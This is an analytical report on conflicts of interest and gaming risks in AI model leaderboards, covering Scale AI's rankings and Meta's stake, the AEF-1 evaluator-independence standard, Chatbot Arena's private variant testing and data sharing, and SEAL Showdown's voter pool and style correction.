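Outside testing ranked those models differently. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Spark 1.1 at 51 on its overall index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 56 for Opus 4.8 (*Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). A model can trail on an overall index and still excel at one skill, and Muse Spark 1.1 came third among all the models the firm had tested on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. However, it trailed the leaders on longer professional tasks, which are closer to what MCP Atlas measures. Those tasks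 still differ too much from MCP Atlas for the result to count as evidence of bias.

Scale does not seem to have relaxed its eligibility rule just for Meta. The MCP Atlas ranking includes two Muse Spark models from Meta and ten models from Anthropic.

### Humanity's Last Exam and Wang's role

Another complaint is about Wang himself, who ran Scale when it helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, and now leads the division at Meta that advertises its scores on the exam.

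The complaint is weaker than it sounds. The Center for AI Safety was a full partner in the exam, and the two organisations released it in January 2025, five months before Meta's investment and 15 months before Muse Spark. Nobody could have picked the questions to suit that model. The questions are also public, so Wang's past role gives Meta little that its rivals cannot download. Contamination remains possible, as with any public test. After Llama 4's release, a Meta executive denied that the company had trained on test sets, Weiss reported. For Muse Spark's runs with web access, Meta says it blocked several sites, including Hugging Face.

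Artificial Analysis ran the exam itself and measured the first Muse Spark at 39.9%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%, according to *Life After Llama*. Muse Spark 1.1 reached 45%, between GPT-5.5 at 44% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 46%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put version 1.2 at 44%. Meta reported 58% for the first model in "contemplating mode", which generates several solutions, refines them and combines the results. Artificial Analysis measured a different setup, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

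Artificial Analysis has some connection to Meta because it helped evaluate version 1.1 before release, but its scores place Meta's models level with their rivals or behind them. If Wang's history with the exam gave Meta an advantage, it was too small to show in those scores.

### Meta's place in Scale's rankings and awards

In late October, Scale Labs listed 19 rankings on its main page. Meta's and Anthropic's models each led at least five. Meta's models were first in tool use, crisis support, asking for missing information, finance and law, and they took the top three places in crisis support, finance and law. In crisis support, the third-placed model, Muse Glimmer 30B, beat every other developer's entry, though its name suggests it is fairly small.

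Meta may have trained its models especially hard for this kind of work, or the criteria may happen to favour the way its models write. The finance and law tasks and their criteria have been public since 2025, so outsiders can investigate, but Meta could also have trained on them. In coding, Claude Opus 5 led both rankings for the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, and no Meta model made the top three. This is only weak evidence against crude favouritism, because coding tests leave the least room for a grader's taste.

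The 2025 awards add little evidence. Scale chose the winners in six categories by their placement on its own leaderboards and SEAL Showdown, according to TechDefused's *Scale introduces 2025 SEAL Models of the Year*, so any bias in those rankings would have carried over into the awards. The awards also came before Muse Spark, when Meta's main model was Llama 4, which Fortune described as "widely panned as a dud".

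A ranking is evidence about favouritism only if we have some idea of where the model would have finished under a neutral evaluator. Meta's five first places therefore do not establish that Scale favoured it. Finishes near the bottom would not have ruled out favouritism either, because a biased evaluator might lift a weak model from fifteenth place to tenth.

### How Scale measures up to AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for independent testing called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). In late November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that the forum's members depend on money and staff from the industry they assess. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman then published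 a critique of the standard too.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". When Scale tests Muse Spark, Meta is the developer. Scale could argue that it meets the requirement because Meta's shares carry no votes. A critic could reply that a 49% owner has financial power even without votes, so whether Scale meets the requirement depends on what counts as control.

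When Scale tests Claude or Gemini, Meta is a competitor of the developer, and section 2.2 does not apply to it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) identified this gap in AEF-1, which requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership but does not expressly bar a competitor's control. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026, after Anthropic had invested in it in 2025. The public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Scale is a more serious case, given the size of Meta's stake.

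Scale falls short most clearly on disclosure. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and section 2.4(3) covers equity held by competitors. Scale Labs names Meta on its main leaderboards page as one of the developers it evaluates, but does not mention Meta's stake there or on the MCP Atlas page. News coverage of the investment does not replace a notice beside the scores. Scale's data contracts with developers it ranks are also potential conflicts.

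The test in Section 2.4(5) is whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. Wang would not count, because he has left Scale. Someone at Scale who was waiting for a job offer from Meta would not count either, which is another gap that Bak-Coleman criticises. Metz reported that other Scale employees were expected to follow Wang to Meta, so this gap matters here.

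Bak-Coleman points to a stricter recusal rule from American cardiology. Guideline panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them. A similar rule would let Scale design tests but not score models from Meta or its rivals. Those models make up nearly every important entry, so someone else would have to run the rankings.

None of these AEF-1 clauses mentions public leaderboards, and their wording better fits an assessment of one company's system. A leaderboard evaluates several developers that all compete with one another. One could still apply the clauses by checking Scale's ties to each developer in turn. But even a ban on control by competitors might not cover Scale, because Meta has no votes. A limit on how much of an evaluator any AI developer may own would be simpler to enforce, and Meta's 49% would exceed any sensible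 limit.

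## Chatbot Arena, SEAL Showdown and the sale of evaluations

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It had no shareholders and no data-labelling business, yet in April 2025 a group of researchers accused it of favouring the largest developers. Scale launched a rival ranking, SEAL Showdown, five months later.

### How public votes become a ranking

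Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) type any prompt and receive answers from two unnamed models. They pick the better answer or declare a tie, then learn the models' names. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by 2025 investors were weighing billions of dollars of spending partly on the basis of the resulting scores.

Arena analyses the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength, π, so that

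P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their contests. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models that have never been paired can still be compared if they share opponents. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like Elo's, on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

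All this assumes that each rating is an unbiased estimate. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena broke that assumption by letting some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only one.

### Private tests before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues combined records of two million contests with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled about 5,800 live contests between January and March 2025 to find out who had made the anonymous models. They counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. The sample contained no private models from academic laboratories.

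The researchers showed that Meta had the opportunity to publish its highest-scoring model, but they could not see the private scores, so they did not show that it had done so or how much it had gained. Meta had also promoted an unreleased version of Llama 4, so anyone who downloaded the model got a different version from the one with the impressive rating.

Arena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It did not dispute the count of 27. It promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests the old policy had left this unclear.

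### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters five copies of the same model, whose true rating is 1,200. Different voters judge each copy on different prompts, so the scores are 1,188, 1,195, 1,201, 1,204 and 1,212. They average 1,200, but the developer publishes only the 1,212. A rival model with a true rating of 1,206 enters once, scores 1,206, and ranks below a worse model.

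The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of copies. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 10 identical copies will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered the same image-reading model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not show a real difference. That is correct, but it does not address the complaint, because a developer free to choose would still have published 1,069.

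The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

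Much of this disagreement comes from mixing luck with real differences between variants. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is about six points, and the best of 50 identical copies would average about 14 points too high. Luck alone would therefore produce roughly Arena's figure. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the gain would have to come from variants that voters actually preferred.

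Arena is right that the effect of luck on a model's score fades as new votes arrive, and it considers finding a developer's best model a useful service. But the variant that scores highest on Arena may only be the one that best suits Arena's voters, and a developer that tests 27 variants is much more likely to find such a variant than one that tests a single model.

### Who received the votes

Arena also gives developers data, because a developer that serves its model through its own API receives visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 models, though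 its official list of retired models included only 47.

Arena complained that the critics had put open models' share at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. The lower number covers only fully open-source models. Adding the published paper's figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, so the two sides barely disagree about the data. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a chat site, but it gives the most data to developers that are already ahead.

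To see whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

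The paper's abstract describes this as a relative gain of up to 112%. Arena fairly objected that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, not the live site. Still, the experiment shows that a model can get much better at the kind of question asked on Arena without getting better at general knowledge.

The critics had a conflict of interest too. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer that Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's open model appeared in few contests. They disclose this, along with their own private tests. Some of their proposals, such as showing open-weight models more often, would help Cohere. Their affiliation is a reason to scrutinize the simulation, whose assumptions they chose, but it matters less for the number of private models, which Arena did not dispute.

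### What Arena changed

Arena initially promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, applies the label to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but replaces the 2,000-vote threshold with "enough fresh votes". Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. A developer that launches a model on Arena before releasing it elsewhere must confirm in writing that the versions are identical, which should prevent another Llama 4 episode.

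The critics' main demands were a ban on withholding scores and a cap on private variants, perhaps of three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test ends. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* let a developer receive a sample of up to 20% of the votes after a private test. The current policy mentions no such limit.

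Arena has also become less specific about which models it shows most. In April 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* listed new and leading models as examples of models Arena might show more often. The current version refers only to "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

### SEAL Showdown

Scale's contributors on Outlier can use an app called Playground to talk to leading models for free. The app occasionally offers a comparison between an answer from the model the contributor was already using and one from another model, with both names hidden. The contributor picks one, rates both good or rates both bad, then continues the conversation. Contributors can skip any comparison before seeing the answers, and Scale told Bloomberg that participation was "voluntary and unpaid".

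Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, contrasted this pool with the hobbyists on other sites. She wrote that it covered more than 100 countries, 70 languages and 200 professional domains, and that Scale could verify each person's age, education and job, which lets it publish separate rankings for groups such as people over 50. But Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) puts the median age at 31 and the share with a college degree at 88.6%. The voters may be more varied than Arena's, but they are hardly a cross-section of the public, and all of them signed up to a platform for training AI.

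Annotator overlap is therefore possible. Scale reports that 95.3% of the contests came from people who took part in fewer than 20 each. This keeps a few enthusiasts from dominating the results but does not correct for a preference that many contributors share.

Scale also has to decide how to adjust for style, and its choice determined which model ranked first. Its voters like long answers. A response 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. On the uncorrected votes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat second. After Scale corrected for length, formatting and loading time, GPT-5 Chat came first and Gemini fourth. There are good reasons to correct for style, and Scale published both results.

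Meta got no visible favour in that first ranking. Its Llama 4 Maverick tied for last among 13 entries, three months after Meta bought its stake in Scale. Llama 4 had a poor reputation, so this result rules out only very crude favouritism.

Some of Showdown's rules address the complaints about Arena. Only publicly available models appear, their scores stay up for at least 30 days, and Scale gives 30 days' notice before removing one. Scale promises never to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, and not to share similar data until it is 60 days old, which leaves it free to sell older data of the same kind. On Arena, 7.3% of December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a delay makes such data less useful for gaming a ranking, but not worthless.

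Scale was still adding models to Showdown in May 2026. That month, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Chat as joint first, and had collected 8,900 votes on the newly released GPT-5.5. Showdown's methodology page is still on the Scale Labs site, but it is less clear how often Scale has updated the ranking since then.

### What outsiders can check

| | Arena | SEAL Showdown |
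|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone who visits | Outlier contributors with verified accounts |
| Ranking method | Open-source code | Published formulas |
| Votes | Partly public | Closed to outsiders |
| Unreleased models | Anonymous tests, with results going to the developer | Not on the public leaderboard |

Showdown has stricter written rules than Arena but is harder to check. Singh and colleagues could document private testing, unequal exposure and unannounced retirements on Arena because it publishes some of its votes and lets anyone use the site. Outside researchers could not do the same for Showdown, so the lack of a similar exposé is weak evidence that Showdown avoids these problems. The case against Showdown rests on Scale's incentives and a plausible way for bias to enter, not on a demonstrated failure.

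Arena's problems also predate its commercial products, so revenue from developers cannot explain them. A ranking needs the best-known models to attract visitors, and that alone can lead an evaluator to accommodate their developers. Separating Scale's leaderboards from its data business would not remove this pressure.

### Who pays

Arena became a company in April 2025 and launched its first commercial product that September. According to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*, it sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which it ranks. Its annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million by June 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

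When Arena became a company, it promised that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". It now has the same kind of conflict of interest as Scale, though with a different product. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an analyst's note, argues that Arena has more to lose from a scandal because its public ranking is its core asset. Surge AI and Mercor, by contrast, use public benchmarks to help sell data and other services. Mercor's annualised revenue has passed $1 billion, ten times what Arena's had reached in June. For a data vendor of that size, a benchmark can pay for itself by bringing in customers, even if nobody buys the evaluation.

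Data vendors also have a reason to criticise rankings they do not control. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them and accused voters of rewarding answers that merely look impressive. It may be right about many of those votes, but it sells expert judgement and so benefits if people conclude that amateurs judge badly.

ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, takes donations instead. Five AI laboratories are helping to fund its third benchmark, and ARC Prize states that donating "does not impact verification scoring". The laboratories have agreed to its standard testing policy, and ARC Prize has recruited four named academics to audit its testing on the hidden questions. Donors can still stop giving, so ARC Prize still has an incentive to favour them. But the auditors can check for favouritism directly, and Scale has named no such reviewers.

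### The comparison with credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate them. Critics of this issuer-pays model blame it for the high ratings agencies gave mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Arena fits this model fairly well because developers pay it for evaluations and it publicly ranks their models, though the rankings are based on visitors' votes. Scale fits less well because it funds its own leaderboards and its customers pay for training data. It is more like an accounting firm that audits a company and also sells it consulting.

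Users of AI can also check a ranking more easily than investors can check a bond rating, by trying the model themselves. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, seven of whom relied heavily on their own testing. All eight distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide, and all preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed benchmarks. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so this preference may have been a first impression. Four wanted to know who the voters were, which is a point in Showdown's favour. Only one raised conflicts of interest in how leaderboards are run. Eight people recruited through one university and its contacts cannot represent the field, but their answers give little reason to expect users to punish an evaluator for its business ties.

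*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an evaluator that depends on developers' money, and cites SEAL as a real-world example. Six imaginary developers compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. When the evaluator is commercial, they can pay for extra submissions and keep the best score. Those who pay also get early information about what a new benchmark rewards, and those with rich parent companies can afford more submissions.

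In 30 runs with rule-based actors, the market became slightly more concentrated among a few developers, but the change was small enough to be chance (p ≈ 0.20). In two runs with language models making the decisions, the market became less concentrated. The gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction also widened in both of those runs, by about 0.01 on average.

Two runs are far too few to establish an effect, and Dave and colleagues present the simulation only as a source of hypotheses. They also built the paying developers' advantages into it, so it cannot show whether a real evaluator would grant those advantages. The simulation has no data vendors and no disclosure rules, so it tests neither Scale's main conflict of interest nor the easiest remedy for it.
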